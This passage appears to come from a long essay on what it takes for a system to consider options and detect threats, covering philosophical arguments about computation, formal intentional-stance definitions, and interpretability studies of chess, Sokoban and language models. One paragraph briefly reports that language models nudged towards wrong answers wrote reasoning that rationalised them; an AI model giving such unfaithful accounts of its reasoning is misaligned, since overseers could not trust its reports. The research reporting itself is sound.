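He also suggested that a high-level description is objectively needed when a system uses one to monitor and control itself. Many tournament chess programs do this. They search one move deeper at a time, check after each round whether their preferred move has changed, and search for longer if it keeps changing. A monitor that compared voltages would be useless for this, because millions of them change in every round whether or not the preferred move does. The program's use of the clock already depends on grouping its physical states by preferred move,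 so no outside observer has to choose that grouping.

*Evolution the computer systems engineer designing minds* makes the much bigger claim that self-monitoring helps explain features of consciousness that some philosophers consider irreducible. A clock-management routine is no evidence for that. Even in chess, self-monitoring doesn't show that the program has preferences. The program must keep track of something at the level of the move list, but a programmer could call it "the top entry" without mentioning a preference. Operating systems monitor queues of print jobs in the same way. Self-monitoring gives us a reason to believe that the programmer's level of description is real, but we need another argument to call the top entry a "preferred move".

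### A stone that defends its king

Some philosophers deny that even the programmer's level is objective. John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that physics alone does not make anything a computer, because people assign the 0s and 1s to the voltages. By the usual definition of computation, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program.

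Hilary Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. An open system is exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity, and Putnam used this exposure to argue that the system never returns to exactly the same physical state.

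The trick is easy to reproduce with an automaton and a stone. The automaton has three states and always cycles from *safe* to *threatened* to *defending* and back to *safe*. The stone sits in the morning sun, and its temperature is recorded every minute.

| Minute | Temperature of the stone | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 °C | safe |
| 1 | 20.1 °C | threatened |
| 2 | 20.2 °C | defending |
| 3 | 20.3 °C | safe |
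| 4 | 20.4 °C | threatened |
| 5 | 20.5 °C | defending |

"Threatened" now means "at 20.1 or 20.4 degrees". Each "threatened" reading is followed by a "defend" reading, as the automaton requires. Because the stone never repeats a temperature, we could label the same six readings to match any other sequence of six states.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an automaton's rules also cover what would happen under other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at minute 1, the stone might have cooled to 20.0 degrees and gone straight from threatened back to safe. The rules forbid this, so the stone does not implement the automaton.

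Chalmers saw that this condition is too weak on its own. Suppose the stone is replaced with a reliable clock that keeps ticking whatever the weather does. If readings 0, 3 and 6 are labelled safe, 1, 4 and 7 threatened, and 2, 5 and 8 defending, the claims about what would happen also come true. If an automaton has states that never occur in a given run, one can add a dial to the clock and let its other positions stand for runs that would have started elsewhere. Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, since a chess program, for example, must respond differently to different moves. But a device that gives the right outputs and records all its inputs can still meet the condition if its states are suitably labelled.

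So Chalmers also required the states to have parts. A chess program's board has sixty-four entries. Each must correspond to its own physical component, so a single clock reading can't represent them all, and each component must change as the program prescribes, given the others. Each entry can hold any of twelve kinds of piece or nothing, which makes 13^64 arrangements, or about 10^71. A machine running the program must be disposed to behave correctly from every arrangement that the program's rules cover, and no stone has that disposition.

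This defeats Putnam's trick, but it fits real computers badly. The memory manager keeps moving the board around, so the entry for the king's square doesn't stay in one component for long. To include computers, we have to let the mapping change over time, as the stone's did. But the computer itself keeps a table of where everything is and uses it whenever the program reads the board, whereas the stone makes no use of the labels in the philosopher's notebook. Chalmers's condition seems to need an amendment along these lines, and Sloman's emphasis on descriptions that a system itself uses is a good starting point.

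A second difficulty is about meaning. In one old game, two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, never the same one twice, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The game therefore has the same structure as noughts and crosses, and a program for one can play the other if someone relabels the keys. When the program blocks, we could say that it has registered two noughts in a line or that it has registered a total of 15 within reach. Chalmers's conditions do not settle which description is right, because both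 have the same structure.

Searle had expected something like this. He allowed that a tighter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought the deeper problem would remain because the symbols would still be relative to an observer. The number game supports him only up to a point, because on either reading the opponent was one move from winning and the program prevented it. The readings differ in what the game is about, and facts about how the program is connected to a screen or an opponent may settle which is right.

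### Definitions that a light switch can meet

Several researchers have tried to express the intentional stance in mathematics, which makes it possible to check exactly what each version lets in.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine whose internal workings are fully known. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the chooser receives only signals about the state of the world, which is hidden. Each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state. The ideal solver keeps a probability for each possible hidden state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every signal, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

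An interpretation assigns such a set of probabilities, ψ(m), to each internal state m of the machine. It is consistent if two things hold. When an input moves the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule yields from ψ(m) and that input. And the machine's output must be the best action for its current probabilities:

output(m) = π\*(ψ(m)),

where π\* is the optimal policy, the rule that gives the best action for any set of probabilities.

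The worked example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, read as its probability that the world is in hidden state 1. The machine gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, which is read as certainty that the world is in hidden state 2. The machine gives output 1, after which the assumed model of the world makes both hidden states equally likely. Input 1 then has a probability of 1/5 if the world is in state 1 and 3/5 if it is in state 2, so after input 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.25. The machine's update rule also changes its number from 0 to exactly 0.25.

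Biehl and Virgo prove that if a machine has a consistent interpretation, the beliefs attributed to it update correctly for any input possible under that interpretation. The beliefs may still be false, because the interpretation depends only on the machine, and the world those beliefs describe may be nothing like the machine's actual environment.

A light switch satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition. Suppose the hidden state is whether somebody wants the room lit, each flick means that this person has changed their mind, and the switch is rewarded when the light matches what they want. Under this interpretation, the switch updates its beliefs perfectly and always takes the best action. The same construction works for any deterministic machine. We give the imagined world one hidden state for each state of the machine, and reward whatever output the machine gives anyway. Biehl and Virgo offered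 their definition as one example and a step towards a general one, so this does not refute them, but it does show that consistency alone is too weak a requirement.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a similar result for a theorist who knows only a system's outward behaviour. The theorist invents an environment with a success signal, which the system may never observe. The behaviour counts as rational in that environment if no other behaviour is more likely to produce at least one success. Together, the environment and signal represent what the system believes and wants.

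Any system can be interpreted as acting optimally, because in an environment where it succeeds whatever it does, all behaviour is equally good. A more demanding test requires an environment in which the system's behaviour is the *only* best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system passes this test if and only if it is deterministic. Random behaviour fails because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Deterministic behaviour passes because a theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A falling stone could then be described as "believing" that it can succeed only by falling exactly as it does.

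McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs an observer infers from a system's behaviour can be mixed up with its goals. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and landing in room X, and otherwise lands in room Y without having succeeded. The rooms look the same. Action A brings another success in X, and action B brings a success in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should choose B, although it is probably in X. An observer would see it act as if it were sure of being in Y. They call the corresponding way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because it assumes that success has not yet happened.

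In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove theorems about which interpretations are permissible, and they doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. But the theorems include no measure of which interpretations are better, which they call a crucial missing part of Dennett's idea. Their framework also cannot distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

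They suspect that limits on memory or computing power may help identify better interpretations. In a classic puzzle, a driver must leave the road at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always leaves, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never leaves, he misses both. Leaving at each exit with a probability of one half succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So for a limited system, random behaviour can be the uniquely best way to pursue a goal.

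### Weighing an agent against a device

A trivial goal such as "fall exactly like this" takes as long to state as the behaviour itself. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built a test that penalises such goals. Their test is similar to Dennett's idea of compression.

The observer considers two hypotheses. A device follows a rule from what it has encountered to what it does next. An agent has a goal and pursues it more or less well. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

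P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices. A family of hypotheses flexible enough to fit anything has to spread its probability thinly, so it scores badly on what actually happened.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed four possible goals, one per balloon. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could respond to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They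 also favoured the agent hypothesis, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

These odds describe the triangle's path. The experimenters could steer the triangle themselves, so it could score as an agent without having a goal or anything else inside it.

The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals should conclude, by odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle is a device, while an observer who allows changes should conclude with even greater confidence that it is an agent. The observer's assumptions matter less than this suggests, because the path was far more probable if the triangle was an agent with changing goals than if it was a device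 or an agent with a fixed goal. An observer who had thought of all three hypotheses would therefore know which to prefer.

The observer's choice of how to measure simplicity is harder to remove. Suppose the observer considers every computable device and favours those with short programs. Some of those programs plan towards a goal, so the device hypothesis can imitate any agent by including the planner in the program, which adds a fixed length. The agent hypothesis can therefore never be favoured by more than that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose a penalty on agents to compensate. This changes the weight of a goal whose description is ℓ bits long from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), but no observation of the system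 could show that this is the right penalty.

Trivial cases do badly on this test, so it improves on a test of consistency alone. But it still doesn't check whether a system has anything resembling an option. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong Go moves without searching ahead. They say the network strongly invites the intentional stance, despite being entirely reactive, because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

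### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize this dependence on the observer in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to those goals. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

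We can draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings in different places. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model. Goals are easy to assign, since a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A program with a fixed table of replies changes its move when the position changes but never changes the table, so whether it adapts depends on whether we count changes in its moves or only changes in the table.

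Abel and colleagues call these choices of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. In physics, a car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but once physicists have chosen the frame, the speed is not up to them, and they can convert it to any other frame. Abel and colleagues have no conversion rule yet. They suggest that frames might be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, which is close to Dennett's reason for not treating a lectern as an agent: doing so doesn't help us predict what it will do. If some frames are better than others in this way, the choice is not entirely arbitrary.

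*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) instead adopts a causal definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone changes the rules of chess so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A program that reads the rules and searches ahead will start exposing its king, whereas one with a fixed table of replies will keep defending it. If an electrician rewires the lamp so that "on" makes the room dark, the switch will behave as before. This test uses more information than the theorems of McGregor and colleagues allow, because it depends on how the behaviour would change under an intervention.

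Kenton and colleagues say that their verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model includes the manufacturer, who would redesign the switch once customers complained, then the switch's behaviour does adapt. One could attribute that adaptation to the manufacturer instead, but this requires a boundary between the manufacturer and the switch. Boundaries are even harder to draw for groups, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites Abel and colleagues alongside work on when one causal model is a coarser version of another. Someone who says that a neuron pursues a goal therefore has to specify where the neuron ends, what counts as its output, and whether the cell itself or its species, through evolution, would adapt if that output began to have different effects.

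## What must happen inside a system for it to consider options?

Orseau and colleagues' test used only the path their triangle took. To find out whether a system considers options, we have to look inside it. Four imaginary chess programs help show what to look for.

The first program has a list that pairs board positions with moves. When the current position matches one on the list, the program plays the paired move. Nothing in the program represents any position except the one on the board, so it has no options to consider.

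The second also plays from a list, but before moving it works out the resulting position so that it can prepare its display. It therefore represents a position that does not exist yet, but only one, and it will play the listed move whatever that position is.

The third works out the position after every legal move and then picks a move at random. It has several positions to choose between but no way to evaluate them.

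The fourth scores all of those positions and shows the scores to spectators, but it plays the move on its list whatever the scores are.

Each program lacks something that the next one has, and what the fourth lacks completes the set. A system considers options when:

- it has states that stand for situations that do not exist, or do not exist yet;
- these states cover at least two situations that it could bring about;
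- it evaluates each of them; and
- what it does depends on how the evaluations compare.

A system that meets all four criteria is deliberative, meaning it builds and compares representations of possible futures before it acts. In a reactive system, the present state and input determine the response without any representation of alternatives. Both kinds of system can be deterministic. The present state of an ordinary chess program that searches ahead also determines its move, but the program arrives at that move by comparing possible futures.

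### A search worked by hand

Suppose Black has three legal moves, A, B and C, and White has two replies to each. The program plays out all six sequences on an internal board and scores each final position, with positive scores favoring Black.

| Black's move | Score after White's first reply | Score after White's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
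| C | +2 | −1 | −1 |

The program assumes that White will choose whichever reply is worse for Black, so the value of each move is the lower of its two scores. It then picks the move with the highest value:

max[min(+3, −5), min(+1, 0), min(+2, −1)] = max[−5, 0, −1] = 0,

which is move B. A program that hoped for the best would have picked A for the sake of the +3. One that averaged the two replies would have found B and C tied at +0.5.

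The choice depends on the comparison, as the fourth criterion requires. If White's strong reply to A had been worth +1 instead of −5, A's value would have been +1 and the program would have played A. If that reply had been worth −2, the program would still have played B, because A would still have ranked last.

The word "considers" fits the whole process from making move A on the program's internal board to comparing A's value with the best value so far. During this process, the internal board stands for a position that does not exist, because the program applies the same rules and scoring to it as it would to a real position, while keeping it separate from the record of the actual game. Listing the legal moves does not count as considering them, since a program needs the same list just to check that its opponent has not cheated. Adding up the pieces in one position does not count either,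 since it is only arithmetic.

The program also represents White's replies, which are options it attributes to White. They are not the program's own options, because it cannot bring them about. It could also be wrong about how White chooses.

Most real programs do not examine every reply. If a program has calculated that B guarantees 0 and the first reply it examines to C scores −1, it can drop C without examining the other reply, since C cannot be worth more than −1. It still seems right to say that the program considered C and rejected it, since a person who sees that a move loses a knight does not usually calculate the rest either.

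The second criterion should not require a system to represent all its alternatives at once, as long as the evaluation of one lasts until the system can compare it with another. Many game-playing programs have only one internal board. They make move A, score the replies, take the move back, and then make move B, so the positions after A and B never exist in the computer at the same time. The program keeps a record of the best move so far and its value, and compares each new move with that.

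None of this depends on the −5 being bad *for the program* in any richer sense than that the scoring routine ranks it low.

### Several states at once

Sloman and Chrisley add a requirement about how such states fit together. They criticize a common version of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, such as what causes it and what it causes. Textbooks often explain functionalism with a finite automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time.

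Sloman describes a running virtual machine as having many parts that run at the same time without having to be synchronized. Some last as long as the machine runs, while others exist only long enough to do a job. Virtual machine functionalism, which Chrisley and Sloman named, therefore identifies mental states with states of these parts. Many mental states exist at once, and each can change while the others stay the same.

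The program in the worked search already keeps track of several things at once. While it scores White's second reply to A, it also has a record of the real board, a list of moves it has yet to try, the best value so far and a clock. The clock runs down regardless of what the program finds, while the best value changes only when the program finishes evaluating a move. Similarly, a human player can be calculating a rook sacrifice while short of time and wanting lunch.

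A mathematician can object that a machine whose parts each have their own state differs from an automaton with one overall state only in how the states are counted. If a machine has ten parts with ten possible states each, counting every combination as one state of the whole gives a textbook automaton with ten billion states that behaves in exactly the same way. Sloman accepts this for machines whose parts are synchronized.

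But describing the program as one big automaton doesn't show whether it meets the fourth criterion. To find out whether the program's choice depends on A's value, someone has to change A's value and leave B's alone, and the automaton has no separate value for A, only ten billion labels. So the objection is right about behaviour, but as Sloman and Chrisley say, describing the program one state at a time leaves out the comparison.

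The requirement that a system have coexisting states that vary separately is easy to meet. A washing machine's drum speed, water temperature and timer all vary separately, yet it has no options. Coexisting states make it possible for a system to consider options, but whether it does so depends mostly on the four criteria.

### A cell that only reacts

A cell in Conway's Game of Life does not meet the first criterion. The cell and its eight neighbours can form 512 patterns of on and off, and Conway's rules fix the cell's next state for each one. The cell has only one bit of state, which records whether it is on or off, so nothing in it represents a pattern that has not occurred.

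The chess programs that Dennett and Sloman imagined running on such a grid could still meet all four criteria, but the program would be doing the search, not any individual cell.

### A table with all the answers

Ned Block's machine is a harder case because it would pass any test of conversation up to a given length. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of that length. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and produces the next line from it. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence at all.

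The chess version is a table that gives a move for every legal position. For the position in the worked example, the entry is "play B". The table gives the same move as the search program in every position, but it meets none of the criteria. It never represents the position after A, so it cannot have rejected A.

Chess players already use something similar in endgame tablebases, which cover every position with up to seven pieces and allow perfect play. But tablebases usually store the result of each position, such as a win for White, instead of the move to play. A program that uses one has to generate its legal moves, look up the position each leads to, and choose the best. It still compares options one move ahead, although the table replaces any further search.

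If someone filled in Block's chess table by running the search program on every position, the program compared moves while the table was being made. Looking up a move later retrieves the result of that comparison without repeating it.

### The behaviourist's reply

A behaviourist will say that the inner process should not matter, because we don't look inside other people's heads before saying that they consider their options. If the table and the search program would make the same move in every possible position, there seems to be nothing left to disagree about.

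Nobody could build a table listing a move for every chess position, because there are more than 10^44 legal positions. A program small enough to exist that plays well in unfamiliar positions must be working out its moves somehow, so good play is evidence of some kind of inner process. But this doesn't support the behaviourist's stronger claim that considering options is nothing more than behaving in the right way.

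Everyday usage doesn't support the behaviourist either. Suppose one grandmaster knows a position from preparation and recalls the right move at once. Another has never seen it, thinks for twenty minutes and finds the same move. We say only the second considered the alternatives. Thinking time is behaviour, so suppose the first grandmaster also waits twenty minutes before moving, to look worried. We would still say the same, even though the two players now differ only in what went on in their heads.

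Sloman similarly notes that parts of a running virtual machine can go for long periods without any contact with input or output, and that their activity can be more complex than the input and output could reveal. Many chess programs, for instance, compare moves during the opponent's turn and discard the results if the opponent plays something unexpected, so those comparisons leave no trace in the game.

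The behaviourist has a good case if the aim is only to predict the opponent's next move. The intentional stance suits the table and the search program equally well for that purpose. The difference between them matters when someone modifies the machine. Raising the stored value of a bishop changes the search program's play in a great many positions at once, but the table has no bishop value to raise.

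### Looking for a search that nobody wrote

An engineer can read the code of an ordinary chess program and find the part that searches through possible moves. A neural network has no such code. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers, and nobody decides what the activations will stand for.

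Researchers have two main tools for finding out what happens inside a network. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from the network's activations, such as a move the network will make later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, although the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations while the network is running and see whether its output changes.

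Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used both on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone, which takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Leela's developers had trained the network to match the results of searches, so it might have been little more than a compressed version of Block's table.

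Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4. Leela receives only the starting position, and the researchers wanted to know whether anything inside it represented the rook on h4.

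The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the altered board, copied the activations for one square, and pasted them into a run on the original board. Pasting them at the square of the *third* move (h4 in the example) had an unusually harmful effect, which in the tenth layer was equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most damaging of the 61 squares that played no special part in each puzzle had, on average, less than a third of that effect on the logarithmic scale the researchers used.

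"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its type. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the network's odds of choosing the correct move at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18% would. A probe could also read off the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random connections.

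This is good evidence for the first criterion, because something in the network represents a move that has not happened, and the network's choice depends on it. However, Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, so the result is weak evidence of how the network picks its moves in general.

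In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that the same network handles several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly from one position to another. This evidence is relevant to the second criterion, but a network could handle two sequences without weighing one against the other.

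### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

The fourth criterion was less straightforward. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extracted the move that Leela's network would have played if it had stopped at each of its fifteen layers. In many puzzles, the top move at a middle layer was the winning one, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the top move at the final layer was different.

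They gathered 8,648 of these positions and repeated the earlier experiments. The look-ahead was working, since the square of the third move still mattered and the same single connection still carried information back from it. In one puzzle, cutting that connection lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead was making the right move more likely, but something else outweighed its effect.

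Sandmann and colleagues think the network failed the forgotten puzzles because of a learned preference for safe play. The winning moves usually involved a sacrifice, and the network's later layers favoured moves that protected its own king. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. The researchers do not claim to know how the preference works in detail.

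A network that fails in this way may still be considering options. A nervous player may see a sacrifice, calculate that it wins, and castle anyway, and we would still say that the player considered the sacrifice. But the failure shows that we cannot predict what a network will play just from finding a look-ahead mechanism in it. The fourth criterion requires the choice to depend on the comparison, and here it depends on both the look-ahead and a preference that can outweigh it.

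### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how one of them wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers first guessed that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme when it got to the end of the line.

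TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that a model writing a rhyming couplet had begun to represent possible rhymes by the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. When researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit", so the planned word had been shaping the words that led up to it.

Later work makes this look less typical. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained probes to predict the next rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. On that evidence alone, all three families would count as planning their rhymes.

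Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and checked which rhyme the model used. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The same intervention had almost no effect on the largest Qwen and Llama models, which changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui altered the activations at the last word of the first line, such as "fright". These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it. They seem to rhyme in the way that Anthropic's researchers had first guessed, by going back to the earlier word when they need it.

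The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates were between 40% and 90%. The difference from the other two models is still much larger than that uncertainty.

Other studies also found that the effect is real but inconsistent. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that researchers can steer the rhyme in many models by changing activations. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard: a model plans only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they write "an" because they already represent "accountant", and removing that representation changes the article. In couplets, models often settled on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

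These models are all far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, many of which write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Such a passage may list several options and compare them in plain English, but that isn't conclusive evidence of considering options either. *What's the plan?* cites earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote explanations that rationalised it. The answer must already have been influencing the model before it wrote the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

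Even the successful rhyme experiments bear mostly on the first two criteria. "Rabbit" and "habit" may both be available at the line break, but if researchers suppress one and the model produces the other, that does not show that the model evaluated them, because a system can switch to a second output without comparing it with the first.

### What would show a comparison

The worked search suggests a better test, which is to check whether the value at which a system gives up one option depends on the value of another. The program plays B, which has a value of 0, and the next best move is C, at −1. If someone gradually lowers B's value, the program switches to C once B falls below −1. If C had been worth −3, the program would have switched only once B fell below −3. A system that merely had a rule against playing B when its value fell below −1 would give up B at the same point whatever C was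 worth. An experimenter who wants evidence of comparison therefore has to vary both options, and most experiments on networks remove or replace only one.

The closest work is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, so it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how the game works and no built-in search procedure. They said they would count the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. This definition is close to the criteria above, but a system could satisfy it with one plan at a time.

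For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had to stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it was still computing them.

For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added activations that meant "never" along the short route and activations that meant a direction at the start of the long route. They then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random activations of similar size.

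| What the intervention redirected | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 94.6% (control 33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The route of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

So the network's representations of routes guide what it does. The evidence that the network evaluates those routes was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which the network marked out an attractive route, then replaced it when it turned out to be blocked.

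*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds the routes. Particular groups of activations stand for moves such as "a box will move right from here" or "a box will move down from here". The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. This is a kind of evaluation, because what would happen at the end of the route determines whether its beginning survives. Wiping the memory of the 59 groups that hold routes lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while wiping 37 other groups lowered it by 10.5%.

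They also found that probes can mislead, because a probe picks up whatever predicts the future move, including activations that merely accompany the plan. In one comparison, interventions based on a probe for the player's movement changed its next action as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when the researchers intervened directly on the groups they had identified. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who repeated their interventions over whole levels they had designed for the purpose.

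The most telling case is a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. At first the network represents both with nearly equal strength. Each representation suppresses the other, and within a couple of steps only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections between the two, both stayed active. Whether a route remains active therefore depends on the strength of the other, which is the kind of dependence the switching test is meant to detect.

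Simple reflexes can also suppress one another, but it would be odd to say that an animal with two competing reflexes was considering its options. In the Sokoban network, though, the competing alternatives are routes several moves long, which the network has built from the predicted effects of each push and checked against the walls. That seems enough to meet all four criteria, at least in levels like this one.

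The comparison is still strange, because long routes do not have weaker activations even though every step slightly reduces the network's reward. The network usually takes a short route because short routes join up first and begin suppressing the others sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They found no state in the network that represents a route's length, although it prefers short routes.

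## What makes something a threat to the system itself?

A system can compare options, as the worked search did, without having anything at stake. But a threat is always a threat to someone or something. If we say that the program discovered a threat, we are therefore claiming that it registered a harm that might happen, not only something already in front of it; that it could have been wrong; and that the harm would be to some interest.

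A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air now, and nothing in it represents a fire that has not started. When burnt toast sets it off, people call this a false alarm only because they bought it to warn them of fires. A fire would be a threat to them, because their house might burn down.

### Passing the move

Chess engines have a routine that finds threats by simulating a pass. The program leaves every piece where it is on its internal board, gives the move to the opponent, and searches for the opponent's best continuation. H.G. Muller's *Micro-Max 4*, which documents a chess program of less than two kilobytes, describes this step under the heading "Detection of Threats". Passing is legal in Go but not in chess, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so the position after the pass cannot come next in the game.

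ChessBio's *null* gives a beginner's opening as an example: 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5. Black is not in check and has lost nothing. But if Black passes, White's queen can take the pawn on f7, which is checkmate because the bishop protects the queen. A routine that reacted only to attacks on the king would miss this threat, because the f7 pawn still blocks the queen's path to the king. Testing a pass reveals the mate, and Black can then look for a move that stops it, such as advancing the g-pawn to block the queen.

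Programmers call the pass a null move and use it mainly to save time. Suppose that earlier in the line being searched, White could have limited Black's advantage to one pawn with a different move. If Black could pass now and still be at least a pawn ahead, a real move would presumably do even better, so White would avoid this line. The program drops it without examining any of Black's real moves. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) explain in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* that the search after a pass is also shallower than usual. If eight plies remain (a ply is one move by one side), a program would normally search seven more after a move, but with a common setting it searches only five after a pass.

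A chess program detects a threat when passing a turn leads to a bad result. Chess Programming Wiki's *Threat Move* defines a threat move as one that refutes the null move, or pass, by a considerable margin. In a forum discussion also titled *Threat Move*, one programmer explains that after finding a threat, the program uses it mainly to decide which moves to search more deeply and which to search less.

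The opponent's best reply is not always the threat, though. White may begin by exchanging queens, an even trade, and then take a knight with a pawn. A program that recorded the queen exchange as the threat would try to avoid it and still lose the knight.

The program cannot pass, so passing is not one of its options. A system could therefore detect threats this way without considering options at all. It would only have to work out what happens if it does nothing.

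### False alarms and missed mates

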